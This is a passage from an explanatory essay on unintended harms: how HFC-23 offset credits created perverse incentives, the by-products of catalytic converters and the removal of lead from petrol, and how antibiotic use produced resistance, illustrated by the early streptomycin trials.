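Burning the HFC-23 from that tonne of HCFC-22 cost at most €351. HCFC-22 sold for 15,000 yuan a tonne in China before its price fell to 8,000 yuan in 2008, very roughly €1,500 and €800. At the peak, a plant therefore earned several times more from destroying HFC-23 than from selling HCFC-22. Even with credits at €6 and after tax, it earned nearly as much from the HFC-23 as from HCFC-22 at its lowest price.

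A manager who made one extra tonne of HFC-23 and burned it would receive 11,700 credits, worth about €70,000 at €6 each. The manager would spend at most €11,700 on incineration and lose a little more than a tonne of refrigerant. The extra HFC-23 would never reach the air, but the buyer of the credits could then emit 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide that nobody had offset. Any scheme that pays for each unit of harm repaired can be exploited in this way if the payment exceeds the cost of the repair and the recipients control how much harm there is to repair.

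Many people foresaw this. The German research institute Öko-Institut (2005) described how much plant operators stood to gain. Eco-Business' *Is the Clean Development Mechanism adding to the production of pollutants?* reports that the Swiss group Noe21 asked for a review of the rules in 2007. Ignorance, in Merton's sense, therefore can't be the explanation. Interest fits better, since the plants, the credit buyers and the Chinese treasury all gained from the trade.

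### The caps and how plants behaved under them

The CDM's officials had also seen the danger and tried to limit it. From the third version of the rules, a plant could earn credits only on HCFC-22 output up to its highest level in a baseline period in the early 2000s. Credits were calculated using the plant's lowest HFC-23 by-product rate from that period, capped at 3%. Plants without three years of operation in the period were ineligible, so the CDM did not, contrary to common belief, pay companies to build new HCFC-22 factories.

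Officials announced the programme in 2003 but based the caps on data through 2004, so plants had time to raise their baselines, and the legal scholar Michael Wara found evidence that some did. Plants also had an incentive to run exactly at their caps. A plant earned no extra credits for making more waste than the caps allowed, but it lost about 12 credits per tonne of HCFC-22 for each tenth of a percentage point it cut below the permitted waste rate.

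Many plants ran at their caps. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) used data from the registered projects to show that plants made significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits. Schneider also concluded that the CDM's rules determined how much HCFC-22 the plants made more than demand did.

The 2010 request gives details for each plant, drawn from 163 monitoring reports. Eleven plants ran at or just above their permitted by-product rate, although for most plants the rate had varied much more before the scheme. One plant started below its permitted rate, then exceeded it in every later report. Another, in China, made 15 to 20 tonnes of HCFC-22 a day until it reached its annual cap, shut down in April 2008 and restarted on 1 May, the first day of its new crediting year. Two plants cut their by-product rate sharply, one of them to 1.1%, during periods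 when they could earn no credits because they had already used up the year's allowance.

Two plants over short periods are weak evidence of what the other seventeen would have done. The clustering just above the caps is stronger evidence, since eleven plants are unlikely to have landed there by chance. A few others ran below their caps and gave up money, perhaps because their managers had not noticed the incentive or did not want to exploit it.

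The extra HCFC-22 also did harm when it leaked. *The Curious Case of HFC-23*, by the American environmental group NRDC, argues that the surplus lowered the price of HCFC-22 and so discouraged makers of air conditioners from switching to safer refrigerants. The price did fall in 2008 even as raw materials became more expensive, though other factors could have caused the drop.

### Russian plants without the caps

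Joint Implementation, a sister scheme to the Clean Development Mechanism, let industrialised countries sell credits to one another, and host countries could approve their own projects. Four Russian projects destroyed HFC-23 and sulphur hexafluoride (SF₆), an even stronger greenhouse gas. Three of them dropped their safeguard caps from their project documents in 2011, and the fourth never had any, according to Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*.

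Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss found that the plants' waste rose to unprecedented levels with no matching rise in useful product, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*. At one plant, waste SF₆ rose from 2% to 16.9% of the useful SF₆. Schneider estimated that the plants received 28 to 33 million credits too many, out of the 54 million that Yeo (2015) reports for all four in *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme*.

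The Russian evidence is stronger than the Chinese data, because the same factories changed their behaviour when the rules changed. It also suggests that the CDM's caps had prevented a good deal of excess HFC-23 production. Russia had no reason to police the credits, since its industry had shrunk so much after the Soviet collapse that it would meet its Kyoto target anyway. In *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015) judged about three-quarters of all Joint Implementation credits unlikely to represent additional cuts.

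### The case that the CDM credits balanced out

Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects from the Clean Development Mechanism*, objected that critics of the CDM counted only the credits issued for HFC-23 that plants would not have produced without them. The critics left out plants that would have exceeded their caps anyway, which had to burn all their HFC-23 but earned no credits for the excess.

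They modelled 12 plants, 11 in China and one in Mexico, that accounted for about 84% of the HFC-23 in the scheme. For each plant they took its 2002 emissions and projected them to 2013 as if the CDM had never existed. In the low projection, plants gradually install incinerators anyway. In the middle one, emissions grow by about a quarter over five years and then stay flat. In the high one, they grow as fast as an earlier forecast for the whole developing world, with no incinerators. The results for the version of the model that they thought closest to the real scheme, in tonnes of HFC-23, were:

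| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credited, but not a real cut | 11,484 | 5,926 | 187 |
| Real cut, but not credited | 3,507 | 5,941 | 34,187 |
| Net change in emissions | +7,977 | −15 | −34,000 |

Munnings and colleagues relied mainly on the middle column and concluded that the errors roughly cancelled. When they made the harsher assumption that two plants, including the one that shut down in April 2008, would have made no HFC-23 without the credits, the middle projection gave a net increase of 2,736 tonnes.

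Schneider disagrees with Munnings and colleagues mostly about what a plant's by-product rate would have been without credits. The Munnings model starts from 2002, when the 12 plants averaged 3.2%, and assumes no later improvement. It allows for plants that inflated their baselines, but not for plants that kept the rate high once they were earning credits, as Schneider found. If every plant would otherwise have run at 1.1%, nearly two-thirds of the credits under a 3% cap paid for HFC-23 that need not have been produced. The 1.1% assumption seems too strict, because optimised American plants ran at 1.5 to 3%, and Munnings and colleagues cite 1.37% for one particularly advanced plant.

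The high projection, on the other hand, overstates the scheme's benefit. The forecast for the developing world includes emissions from new factories, which could not join the scheme, so it is a poor guide to how much an old plant would have grown.

A comparison in tonnes of HFC-23 also leaves out a point in the scheme's favour. A tonne earned 11,700 credits, but at today's GWP it would have done as much warming as 14,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. With output unchanged, a plant with a 3% cap therefore did net good as long as its rate without credits would have been above about 2.4%:

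$$3\% \times \frac{11{,}700}{14{,}700} \approx 2.4\%$$

In 2023, the world's factories reported generating about 24,400 tonnes of HFC-23 while making nearly 1.2 million tonnes of HCFC-22, a rate of about 2.1%, though some of those factories are newer and more efficient than the CDM plants. Without payment, the CDM plants would probably have generated HFC-23 at a rate between 2.1% and 3.2%, so the scheme likely left emissions about the same or somewhat lower. It was expensive, since the credits that EIA counted cost €775 million and burning the gas they covered cost at most €129 million.

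### Tighter rules, then a ban

Schneider proposed a much stricter benchmark for the by-product rate. Calel (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, a comment that borrowed Schneider's title, thought this would not fix the underlying problem. In his two-move game, a company decides whether to run a polluting plant that is profitable only with credits, and then the CDM's board decides whether to grant them. The board would rather the plant did not run, but once it is running, refusing credits means that the gas goes into the air, so the board grants them. The company knows this in advance and runs the plant. Calel advised finding a way for the board to refuse credibly, or else paying for the incinerators directly from an international fund. NRDC also wanted payments to cover only the extra cost and a reasonable return.

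The board was less helpless than in Calel's model. It suspended credits for the projects while it reviewed the rules, and a later version of the rules cut the default by-product rate to 1%. On the buyers' side, New Zealand went further and barred companies in its carbon market from using HFC-23 credits from December 2012. The European Union did the same after April 2013.

Calel's problem then returned in another form, because plants with no credits to sell had no reason to keep their incinerators running. Munnings and colleagues cite an estimate that the CDM plants would emit the equivalent of 112 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year if they stopped destroying HFC-23. Governments responded with orders and subsidies. India required its factories to destroy all their HFC-23 from 2016, and China reported that its factories destroyed 45% of theirs in 2015 and 99.8% by 2018. Since 2020, or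 since they ratified it, if later, the Kigali Amendment has obliged countries to destroy by-product HFC-23 "to the extent practicable". For projects that the Montreal Protocol's fund supports, this means emitting no more than one kilogram of HFC-23 per tonne of product.

### Measured and reported emissions

Atmospheric scientists can check these reports by measuring HFC-23 at remote stations. Since they know how slowly it breaks down, they can calculate how much the world must have emitted to produce the rise they see. In *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions*, Stanley, Say and colleagues (2020) found that global emissions rose between 2014 and 2017, when the Chinese and Indian measures should have cut them by 87%.

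HFC-23 emissions peaked at about 17,000 tonnes a year in 2018 and 2019 and have stayed at about 14,000 since 2022, according to *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026) by the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, the Montreal Protocol's technical advisers. Countries reported 1,003 tonnes for 2024. Other known sources, such as the manufacture of fluoropolymers, bring the total to between 1,500 and 3,500 tonnes. That leaves roughly 10,000 tonnes a year that the panel cannot explain, equivalent to about 147 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The panel doubts that countries' reports cover every source.

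Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Decision XXXVI/3*, used measurements from a station on a South Korean island to estimate that eastern China emitted 5,600 tonnes of HFC-23 in 2023, while China reported 900 for the whole country. The difference accounts for about 40% of the global gap between reported and estimated emissions. Adam and colleagues conclude that if HCFC-22 factories are still China's main source, they must be destroying less HFC-23 than China reports. The source of much of the remaining gap is unknown, because monitoring stations cannot yet detect emissions from India, which reported zero, or from Russia.

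Reported and measured HFC-23 emissions agreed well for the 20 years before 2015, then diverged just after the CDM payments ended. Plants that sold credits had to document every tonne they burned, so the credit scheme may have produced better evidence of destruction than a legal duty with self-reporting does. The timing is only suggestive, since the figures also agreed in the decade before the credits existed.

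Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels* reports that China has only about two dozen of these factories and that a well-run incinerator destroys 99.9% of the gas at little cost. The Ozone Secretariat reported that in November 2026 the Montreal Protocol's members asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share their measurements voluntarily, but could not agree on how to set up new monitoring stations in the regions that lack them.

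## Catalytic converters and unleaded petrol

A catalytic converter destroys waste gases after they are produced, as the incinerators that burned HFC-23 did. Exhaust from a petrol engine flows through a ceramic honeycomb thinly coated with platinum, palladium or rhodium, which speed up reactions that turn poisonous gases into mostly harmless ones. Converters also make nitrous oxide, ammonia and sulphuric acid, which the engine alone would emit in much smaller amounts. Because lead ruins the metal coating, oil companies had to sell petrol without it.

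### How the catalyst works

Petrol that burns completely leaves only carbon dioxide and water. In an engine, some of it burns only partly and leaves carbon monoxide, which reduces the amount of oxygen blood can carry, and some hydrocarbons do not burn at all. The heat also makes nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine into nitrogen oxides. Sunlight turns hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides into ozone, the main irritant in smog.

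The first converters, in 1975, were two-way catalysts, meaning that they dealt with carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons only. Platinum and palladium hold oxygen and carbon monoxide on their surface, where the two can react at a much lower temperature than in open air. Hydrocarbons burn up in the same way:

$$2\,\text{CO} + \text{O}_2 \rightarrow 2\,\text{CO}_2$$

$$\text{C}_m\text{H}_n + \left(m + \tfrac{n}{4}\right)\text{O}_2 \rightarrow m\,\text{CO}_2 + \tfrac{n}{2}\,\text{H}_2\text{O}$$

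Nitrogen oxides need the opposite treatment, since something has to take their oxygen away. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Recent progress of Rh‐based three‐way catalysts*, explain why rhodium does this best. It grips nitric oxide (NO) and splits it into a nitrogen atom and an oxygen atom more readily than the other two metals do. Nitrogen atoms then pair off and leave as ordinary nitrogen gas, while carbon monoxide carries off the oxygen:

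$$2\,\text{NO} + 2\,\text{CO} \rightarrow \text{N}_2 + 2\,\text{CO}_2$$

A converter that does all three jobs is a three-way catalyst. It works only if the engine burns about 14.6 kilograms of air per kilogram of petrol. AEA Technology's *Background to the operation of three ways catalysts* gives a tolerance of only about 0.05 either side of that ratio. With too much air, the spare oxygen reacts with the carbon monoxide before the nitric oxide can, and nitrogen oxides escape. With too much petrol, there is too little oxygen to burn the carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons. A sensor therefore measures oxygen in the exhaust, and a computer corrects the fuel supply up to once a second. The mixture still fluctuates slightly, so the coating contains cerium oxide, which stores oxygen when there is too much and releases it when there is too little. Carmakers first sold this system in 1979.

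Lead in petrol disables catalytic converters. Since the 1920s oil companies had added a lead compound to petrol to stop knocking, in which fuel explodes too early in the cylinder. The lead leaves the engine with the exhaust and coats the catalyst's metal, so the gases can no longer reach it.

### How much cleaner cars became

In 1970 Congress ordered a 90% cut in car emissions and left the method to the manufacturers. White House papers from May 1975, in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Auto Emissions (3)* folder, give the standards of the time in grams per mile. They also state that 1975 cars emitted 83% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons, and 11% less nitrogen oxides, than cars from before 1968. The figures in the first row follow from these percentages.

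| | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars before 1968 | about 9 | about 88 | about 3.5 |
| 1974 standard, no converter | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| 1975 national standard | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| 1975 California standard | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Limits in the law for 1978 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 |

Changes to engines had already removed about two-thirds of the carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons before any car had a converter. The two-way catalyst roughly halved what was left. Nitrogen oxides fell much later, after the three-way catalyst arrived, but by 2007 American carmakers had to average 0.07 grams per mile, about 98% below the pre-1968 level. The legal scholar Ann Carlson puts the overall improvement since 1970 at 99% in Resilience's *How California’s war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules made* (2026). Better fuel injection and engine computers account for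 part of that improvement, although engineers developed much of this equipment because the three-way catalyst needed it.

### Nitrous oxide

When a nitrogen atom on the rhodium surface meets a whole molecule of nitric oxide instead of another nitrogen atom, the two can leave together as nitrous oxide (N₂O), a greenhouse gas with a global warming potential of 273. This happens mostly while the catalyst is warming up, because a cool catalyst leaves many nitric oxide molecules unsplit. An old catalyst makes more N₂O because it has less exposed metal and needs to get hotter before it works properly.

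The best early measurements are in *Emissions of Nitrous Oxide from Highway Mobile Sources* (Michaels, 1998), an EPA report that pooled published tests with new ones on 23 vehicles. Early cars with aged three-way catalysts emitted an average of 81.5 milligrams of nitrous oxide a mile, compared with 47 for new catalysts and 17 for cars without catalysts. An earlier Canadian inventory assumed that cars with aged three-way catalysts travelled 9.4 kilometres on a litre of petrol. Burning a litre releases about 2,350 grams of carbon dioxide, so these cars would emit about 400 grams of carbon dioxide a mile.

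$$\text{N}_2\text{O:}\quad 0.0815\ \text{g} \times 273 \approx 22\ \text{g CO}_2\text{-equivalent per mile}$$

$$\text{CO}_2\text{:}\quad \frac{1.609\ \text{km}}{9.4\ \text{km/l}} \times 2{,}350\ \text{g/l} \approx 402\ \text{g per mile}$$

Nitrous oxide adds about 5.5% to the warming effect of a car with a catalytic converter. Without the converter it would add about 1%, so the converter is responsible for a little over 4%. Both percentages come from uncertain averages. The average for cars without converters is based on three measurements, and the tests behind the 81.5-milligram average for cars with converters ranged from 6 to 190 milligrams.

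Even so, they were much better than the number they replaced. A draft of the United States' greenhouse gas inventory had used 274 milligrams a mile for cars with three-way catalysts, which would have added nearly 19% to the warming effect of the car in the example. Michaels traced that number back through five publications and found that about 90% of it rested on one European car fitted with eight catalysts that never went into production. Michaels' office regulated vehicle emissions and had an interest in a lower figure, but the trail of references is strong evidence against the higher one.

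Sulphur in petrol affected nitrous oxide emissions more than mileage did. In eight cases the EPA tested the same vehicle on ordinary petrol and on a low-sulphur test fuel. Ordinary petrol always produced more nitrous oxide, 2.6 times as much on average. Newer low-emission cars produced 78 milligrams a mile on ordinary petrol and 28 on the low-sulphur fuel. Low-sulphur petrol could therefore prevent much of the harm without any change to the converter.

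### Ammonia and metal dust

Ammonia forms when the nitrogen from nitric oxide picks up hydrogen. In one route that Jiang and colleagues describe, a nitrogen atom on the rhodium joins a carbon monoxide molecule, and the combined fragment moves to the alumina beneath the metal, where it reacts with water to form ammonia and carbon dioxide. Plenty of carbon monoxide and little nitric oxide favour ammonia, while the reverse favours nitrogen and nitrous oxide. The most ammonia therefore forms when the engine runs slightly rich, with too much petrol for its air, which is also the easy way to keep nitrogen oxides low.

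Ammonia matters in cities because it turns gases into particles small enough to reach deep into the lungs. It reacts with nitric acid, which forms in the air from nitrogen oxides:

$$\text{NH}_3 + \text{HNO}_3 \rightarrow \text{NH}_4\text{NO}_3$$

Seventeen grams of ammonia can form 80 grams of ammonium nitrate. Farms emit far more ammonia than cars do, but cars release it in the same streets as the nitrogen oxides. Ammonium nitrate needs both to form, however, and the converter destroys many times more nitrogen oxide than it turns into ammonia, so a net increase in nitrate particles is unlikely. A converter that made less ammonia would still be better.

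Exhaust and vibration also wear metal particles off the coating. *Anthropogenic platinum group element (Pt, Pd, Rh) concentrations in PM10 and PM2.5*, a study of the air in Kolkata, reports that these metals naturally occur in the Earth's crust at 0.4 parts per billion or less. Converters use 37% of the world's platinum, 72% of its palladium and 79% of its rhodium, and researchers have found elevated levels of all three in the environment since the 1990s. Platinum salts cause asthma in refinery workers, but converters shed mostly plain metal, which is much less reactive. The case that roadside levels cause harm is therefore weak so far, although the particles will keep accumulating as long as people drive petrol cars.

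### The sulphuric acid alarm of 1975

Petrol contains a little sulphur, which burns to sulphur dioxide in the engine. A catalyst that adds oxygen to carbon monoxide also adds it to some of the sulphur dioxide, and the product combines with water vapour to form a fine mist of sulphuric acid:

$$2\,\text{SO}_2 + \text{O}_2 \rightarrow 2\,\text{SO}_3 \qquad \text{SO}_3 + \text{H}_2\text{O} \rightarrow \text{H}_2\text{SO}_4$$

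The EPA's own health researchers raised the alarm. According to *Engineering the Environment* (Lee, 2013), a history of the agency's first decade, these researchers, based in North Carolina, opposed its engineers in Ann Arbor, Michigan, who tested cars and saw no way to meet the standards without catalytic converters. One researcher, John Moran, argued in 1974 that the EPA had to make sure that devices for cutting regulated pollutants did not increase unregulated ones. He listed the catalyst's metals as a possible cause of asthma and lung cancer, and the acid as another danger. He later took his case to the press.

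By early 1975 government scientists agreed that sulfuric acid from car exhaust was harmful and that cars with converters emitted about fifty times as much of it as cars without, but they disagreed about how much would build up beside roads, and when. White House papers in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Auto Emissions (1)* folder contain a forecast that serious health problems could begin between 1979 and 1981, or in 1977 if every state adopted California's standards and the weather was bad. California's standards required an air pump that fed extra oxygen to the catalyst, which roughly doubled the acid emitted. The government's acting health chief, Theodore Cooper, wrote that the hazard "substantially outweighs the potential health benefits" of the converter, while staff at the Department of Transportation thought the benefits outweighed the hazard.

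None of the remedies was cheap. Taking the sulphur out of petrol would cost refiners $2 to $4 billion. Banning converters would raise fuel use by about 10% for several years, because carmakers would have to control pollution inside the engine, making it less efficient.

In March 1975 the EPA's head, Russell Train, kept the converter but postponed the stricter 1977 limits on carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by a year, and recommended a longer delay. He also promised a limit on sulphuric acid for 1979 cars. He reasoned that slightly dirtier exhaust would do a small, familiar harm, while tighter limits might do a large, unknown one. The carmakers had petitioned for the one-year delay (Bogosian and Mates, 1978, *Automobile Emissions Control*).

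General Motors tested the forecast in October 1975 by driving 352 cars, all with catalysts and air pumps, around a 10-kilometre track to imitate a motorway carrying 5,462 cars an hour. The tests ran on 17 days, mostly in the early morning, when still air traps exhaust near the ground. The company's paper, *General Motors sulfate dispersion experiment*, describes how researchers also released sulphur hexafluoride, an easily traced gas, and sampled it and the sulphate (the form in which they measured the acid) at 20 points. The two spread in the same way, so researchers could calculate the cars' sulphate emissions by multiplying the ratio of sulphate to tracer by the known release of tracer.

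In each half-hour test, the largest rise in sulphate beside the track was between 3 and 15 micrograms per cubic metre, and the rise was smaller higher up and farther away. Inside the cars, sulphate rose by 4 micrograms per cubic metre on average. General Motors had invested heavily in converters and so was not a neutral judge, but the EPA took its own measurements at the track. In its paper, also called *General Motors sulfate dispersion experiment*, the EPA found that 12% of the sulphur in the fuel came out as particles. This was 5.6 milligrams of sulphur a mile, equivalent to about 17 milligrams of sulphuric acid.

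*Chemical speciation of sulfate emissions from catalyst-equipped automobiles under ambient conditions*, another study of the same test, found that ammonia in the air neutralised half of the acid within tens of seconds. This is consistent with the EPA finding acid 20 metres downwind, because even a light wind of two metres a second covers that distance in ten seconds. People living next to a motorway would have breathed some acid, and people a few streets away very little.

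The EPA's North Carolina laboratory, where the alarm had started, reported in April 1976 that emissions were lower than it had expected. *Sulfate emissions from catalyst-equipped automobiles on the highway*, a later Ford study of traffic in a tunnel, concluded that the acid had not become a serious problem after three years of converters, and that diesel trucks produced about two-thirds of the sulphate that vehicles added to the tunnel's air. Ford cautioned that the result might not hold in California or for later cars. Long afterwards, Train said in an EPA interview, *Russell E. Train*, that backing the converter "seems to have been the right decision".

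The delay probably did little harm to public health. A White House review estimated that the choice among the proposed standards would make little difference to city air by 1985, since most hydrocarbons came from other sources and old cars were going out of use anyway. The White House also wanted better fuel economy and lower car prices, so its estimate is somewhat suspect. Congress kept Moran's principle, at least on paper, by requiring the EPA in 1977 to ban any emission-control device that adds an unreasonable risk to public health.

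### Lead comes out of petrol

The removal of lead was a benefit that hardly featured in these arguments. In 1974, to protect the catalyst, the EPA ordered that new cars with converters use unleaded petrol. But lead also damages children's developing brains, and every car burning leaded petrol was spreading it as dust. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* reports that lead in the snow of the high Arctic fell rapidly after 1975. Carlson writes that the air of Los Angeles held 50 times as much lead in the 1970s as it does now and that the amount in children's blood has fallen sharply.

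Converters were only part of the reason lead in petrol fell. The EPA had also limited lead on health grounds, and in 1976 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the limits against a challenge by makers of lead additives. Older cars kept using leaded petrol for years. EPA (1985) announced a cut from 1.1 grams of lead per leaded gallon to 0.1 by January 1986 because lead in the environment was still a major health problem ten years after the first converters. The health rules removed much of the remaining lead. But converters had by then created a national supply of unleaded petrol, and fewer drivers needed leaded petrol each year, which must have made the final cuts much easier.

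Europe could have adopted catalytic converters without giving up leaded petrol. In *Car Exhaust Catalysts for Europe* (1981), the platinum company Johnson Matthey announced a catalyst that lasted 50,000 kilometres on leaded petrol. If American engineers had had such a catalyst in 1975, cars would still have emitted less carbon monoxide, but lead might have stayed in petrol much longer, because it was the early converters' inability to tolerate lead that led to its removal.

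### MTBE

Lead had raised petrol's octane rating, its resistance to knocking, so refiners needed a replacement. Many in the United States chose methyl tert-butyl ether (MTBE). MTBE also contains oxygen, which helps petrol burn completely, and its use grew further in the 1990s, when federal rules required oxygen in petrol in smoggy areas.

MTBE dissolves more easily in water than most of the chemicals in petrol, and soil microbes break it down more slowly. When underground tanks at filling stations leaked, it travelled ahead of the rest of the fuel and into wells. Very small amounts make water taste like turpentine. In the 1990s, Santa Monica, California, had to close wells that supplied much of its drinking water. California, New York and other states later banned MTBE, and refiners replaced it mainly with ethanol.

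MTBE was a regrettable substitution, but a milder one than it looks. It mainly spoiled the taste of water and left towns paying to treat or replace it, and evidence of illness is limited. The tanks were leaking before MTBE was introduced, and were worth repairing whatever the petrol contained. The oxygen rules also caused part of the harm, so unleaded petrol is not to blame for all of it. The mistake was still avoidable, because chemists could have measured MTBE's solubility in water in an afternoon.

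### Newer catalysts and rules

Diesel engines run with excess air, so a three-way catalyst cannot remove their nitrogen oxides. New trucks instead inject urea into the exhaust. The urea turns into ammonia, which reacts with the nitrogen oxides on a second catalyst, a process called selective catalytic reduction (SCR). Too much urea lets ammonia escape from the exhaust pipe, and side reactions produce nitrous oxide. California's emissions model used to assume 1.6 grams of nitrous oxide per gallon of diesel, equivalent to about 4% of the fuel's carbon dioxide. According to *N2O Emissions Update*, from the state's air regulator, CARB, the latest version uses measurements from trucks with SCR instead.

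The European Union's newest emissions standard, Euro 7, is stricter for trucks than for cars. A European Parliament summary lists tighter exhaust limits for buses and trucks, including a first limit on nitrous oxide. For cars and vans, Euro 7 keeps the gas limits of Euro 6, which cover neither nitrous oxide nor ammonia, so European cars may go on emitting both. Euro 7 has applied to new types of car and van since 29 November 2026 and will apply to all new cars and vans a year later, except those from small manufacturers.

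Euro 7 makes manufacturers responsible for ageing catalysts over more of a vehicle's life. In March 2026, IGARR's *Durability multipliers for gaseous pollutants of heavy-duty vehicles* (2026) reported a proposal to multiply the limits for trucks and buses by 1.2 once the vehicles pass their main lifetime, to allow for wear. In the United States the trend is less clear. MECA (2026), which represents emission-control makers, urged the EPA in July not to delay its Tier 4 standards for conventional pollutants, due to start with 2027 models.

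Low-sulphur petrol has done more to reduce the converters' harmful by-products than any limit on a single one. The United States introduced standards for it in the early 2000s, about three decades after Moran's warning, and they reduced both nitrous oxide and acid mist. In Graham and Wiener's terms, this was a risk-superior move. The White House had estimated the cost of an early version in 1975.

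### Net effect

*Looking Back at 50 Years of the Clean Air Act*, by Aldy, Auffhammer and colleagues, concludes that researchers cannot yet compare the total costs and benefits of the law that brought in the converter. No one can put a single figure on the converter's net effect, but its benefits clearly outweigh its harms. Converters, with the engine controls they required, removed most of three dangerous pollutants and hastened the end of leaded petrol. The harms include a few per cent of extra warming, some ammonia, metal dust of doubtful importance and contaminated wells.

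In the 1970s, cars with catalysts may have caused less warming than cars without them. Nitrous oxide from a two-way catalyst added about 2.4% to a car's warming effect, by Michaels' averages and the same fuel economy as above, while cars without catalysts would have burned 10% more fuel, according to the White House papers. This comparison holds only if carmakers had to meet the same standards either way, and only for the few years until better engines arrived.

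Carbon dioxide is the one major exhaust gas the converter was not designed to remove, and total emissions depend on how much people drive. Lead from the decades before 1975 also remains in city soil, where children still swallow it with dust, and later changes to cars or petrol cannot remove it.

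## Antibiotics and resistant bacteria

Antibiotics are drugs that kill bacteria or stop them growing. When doctors began to use penicillin widely in the 1940s, tuberculosis killed more young adults in Europe and North America than any other cause, and heart valve infections were nearly always fatal. Within a generation, antibiotics had made both much less deadly. But antibiotics have also become less effective, because every use favours the bacteria that can survive it. Each course therefore makes the same drug slightly less likely to work for other people.

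### How resistance arises

A bacterium copies its DNA every time it divides and occasionally makes a mistake, called a mutation. Most mutations are useless or harmful to the cell. A few protect it from a drug, for instance by altering the part the drug attacks or by producing an enzyme that breaks the drug down. Streptomycin jams the ribosomes that bacteria use to build proteins, and a small change in one part of the ribosome can stop the drug from attaching. Such mutations happen at random, with or without the drug. A person with a serious infection may carry hundreds of millions of bacteria, so a mutation that occurs in one cell in a million is almost certain to be present before treatment starts.

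Bacteria also pass genes to one another. Many resistance genes sit on plasmids, small loops of DNA that one bacterium can copy into another, sometimes of a different species. A single plasmid may protect against several drugs. Some resistance genes are far older than the medical use of antibiotics. Streptomycin and many other antibiotics come from soil microbes, which need protection against the antibiotics they make.

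An antibiotic kills susceptible bacteria and leaves the resistant ones with more food and room. Biologists call conditions like these, which let resistant organisms outbreed susceptible ones, selection pressure. Alexander Fleming, the London bacteriologist who discovered penicillin in 1928, used this effect years before doctors had a usable drug. In his Nobel lecture, *Penicillin*, Fleming (1945) recalled that he first used the substance in culture plates, where it suppressed the common throat bacteria and let the microbe that causes whooping cough, which penicillin did not harm, grow without competition. A doctor who treats a patient with an antibiotic unintentionally does much the same thing to the bacteria in the patient's body.

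### Fleming's warning

Fleming ended the lecture by warning that people might take too little penicillin. An overdose was not a concern because the drug is hardly poisonous. But researchers could easily make microbes resistant in the laboratory by exposing them to doses too weak to kill them, and he said the same had occasionally happened in patients. He then imagined a time when anyone could buy penicillin in a shop. A Mr X takes a little for his sore throat, his streptococci become resistant, and he infects his wife. She develops pneumonia, penicillin fails and she dies. Fleming blamed Mr X and drew the moral "If you use penicillin, use enough."

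This is a transfer in Graham and Wiener's sense, since Mr X takes the drug and his wife suffers the harm. Good advice has had so little effect because a patient who takes an antibiotic just in case gets all of the possible benefit, while the loss of effectiveness is spread over everybody who may need the drug later.

Fleming's warning about weak doses covers only part of the problem. A weak dose lets partly resistant bacteria survive, but a full dose also selects for resistance among the billions of harmless bacteria in the gut and on the skin, which can pass their genes to dangerous species. Viruses cause most sore throats, and penicillin does not affect viruses, so Mr X probably did not need it. The streptococcus that causes many of the other sore throats is one of the few common bacteria that penicillin still kills reliably.

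Doctors gave similar warnings about streptomycin. In *Streptomycin* (1951), Corner and Mason called resistant strains "a potential menace to the rest of the community" and condemned indiscriminate use of the drug. Ignorance, the first of Merton's explanations for unforeseen harm, therefore doesn't explain the harm from antibiotics any better than it explains the harm from the HFC-23 credits.

### The streptomycin trials

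Selman Waksman's laboratory in the United States announced streptomycin in 1944. Unlike penicillin, it killed the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. Britain was short of dollars after the war and could buy only a little, so the government's Medical Research Council used it for trials. Patients with tuberculous meningitis almost always died, so any recovery would show that the drug worked. Tuberculosis of the lungs was harder to study because many patients recovered without drugs. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill argued that it would be unethical not to compare the drug with the standard treatment, bed rest.

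John Crofton, a doctor who worked on the trial, described it much later. According to Crofton (2004), in *The MRC randomized trial of streptomycin and its legacy*, it took patients aged 15 to 30 with advancing disease in both lungs. Sealed envelopes, in an order based on random numbers, determined who got streptomycin as well as bed rest. Three specialists graded the monthly X-rays without knowing which patients had received the drug. These were his figures for deaths:

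| | Streptomycin and bed rest (55 patients) | Bed rest alone (52 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Died in the first six months | 4 | 15 |
| Died in the next six months | 8 | 9 |
| Died within the year | 12 (22%) | 24 (46%) |

Streptomycin clearly saved lives, but much of its benefit came early in treatment. Crofton watched patients at the Brompton Hospital in London improve and then get worse as their bacteria became resistant, especially after the fourth month. The MRC had planned a six-month course but cut it to four. American doctors had already found that bacteria from treated patients could often withstand 500 to 1,000 times as much streptomycin as before treatment.

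In the second half of the year, 8 of the 51 surviving streptomycin patients died (16%), against 9 of the 37 surviving patients on bed rest alone (24%). The sickest patients on bed rest alone had already died by then, which would have made the remaining group look healthier. The numbers were too small to show how much protection remained. Streptomycin alone plainly did not cure many people, since doctors could still grow the bacteria from the sputum of 47 of the 55 treated patients at six months.

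The next drug, para-aminosalicylic acid (PAS), came from the Swedish researcher Jörgen Lehmann. Given alone, it also led to resistance. The MRC then ran a trial of streptomycin and PAS, separately and together, and published the results in 1950. The combination cured more patients and prevented resistance better, according to *Brain Tuberculosis*, a review of the disease's history. Crofton called it far more effective than either drug alone.

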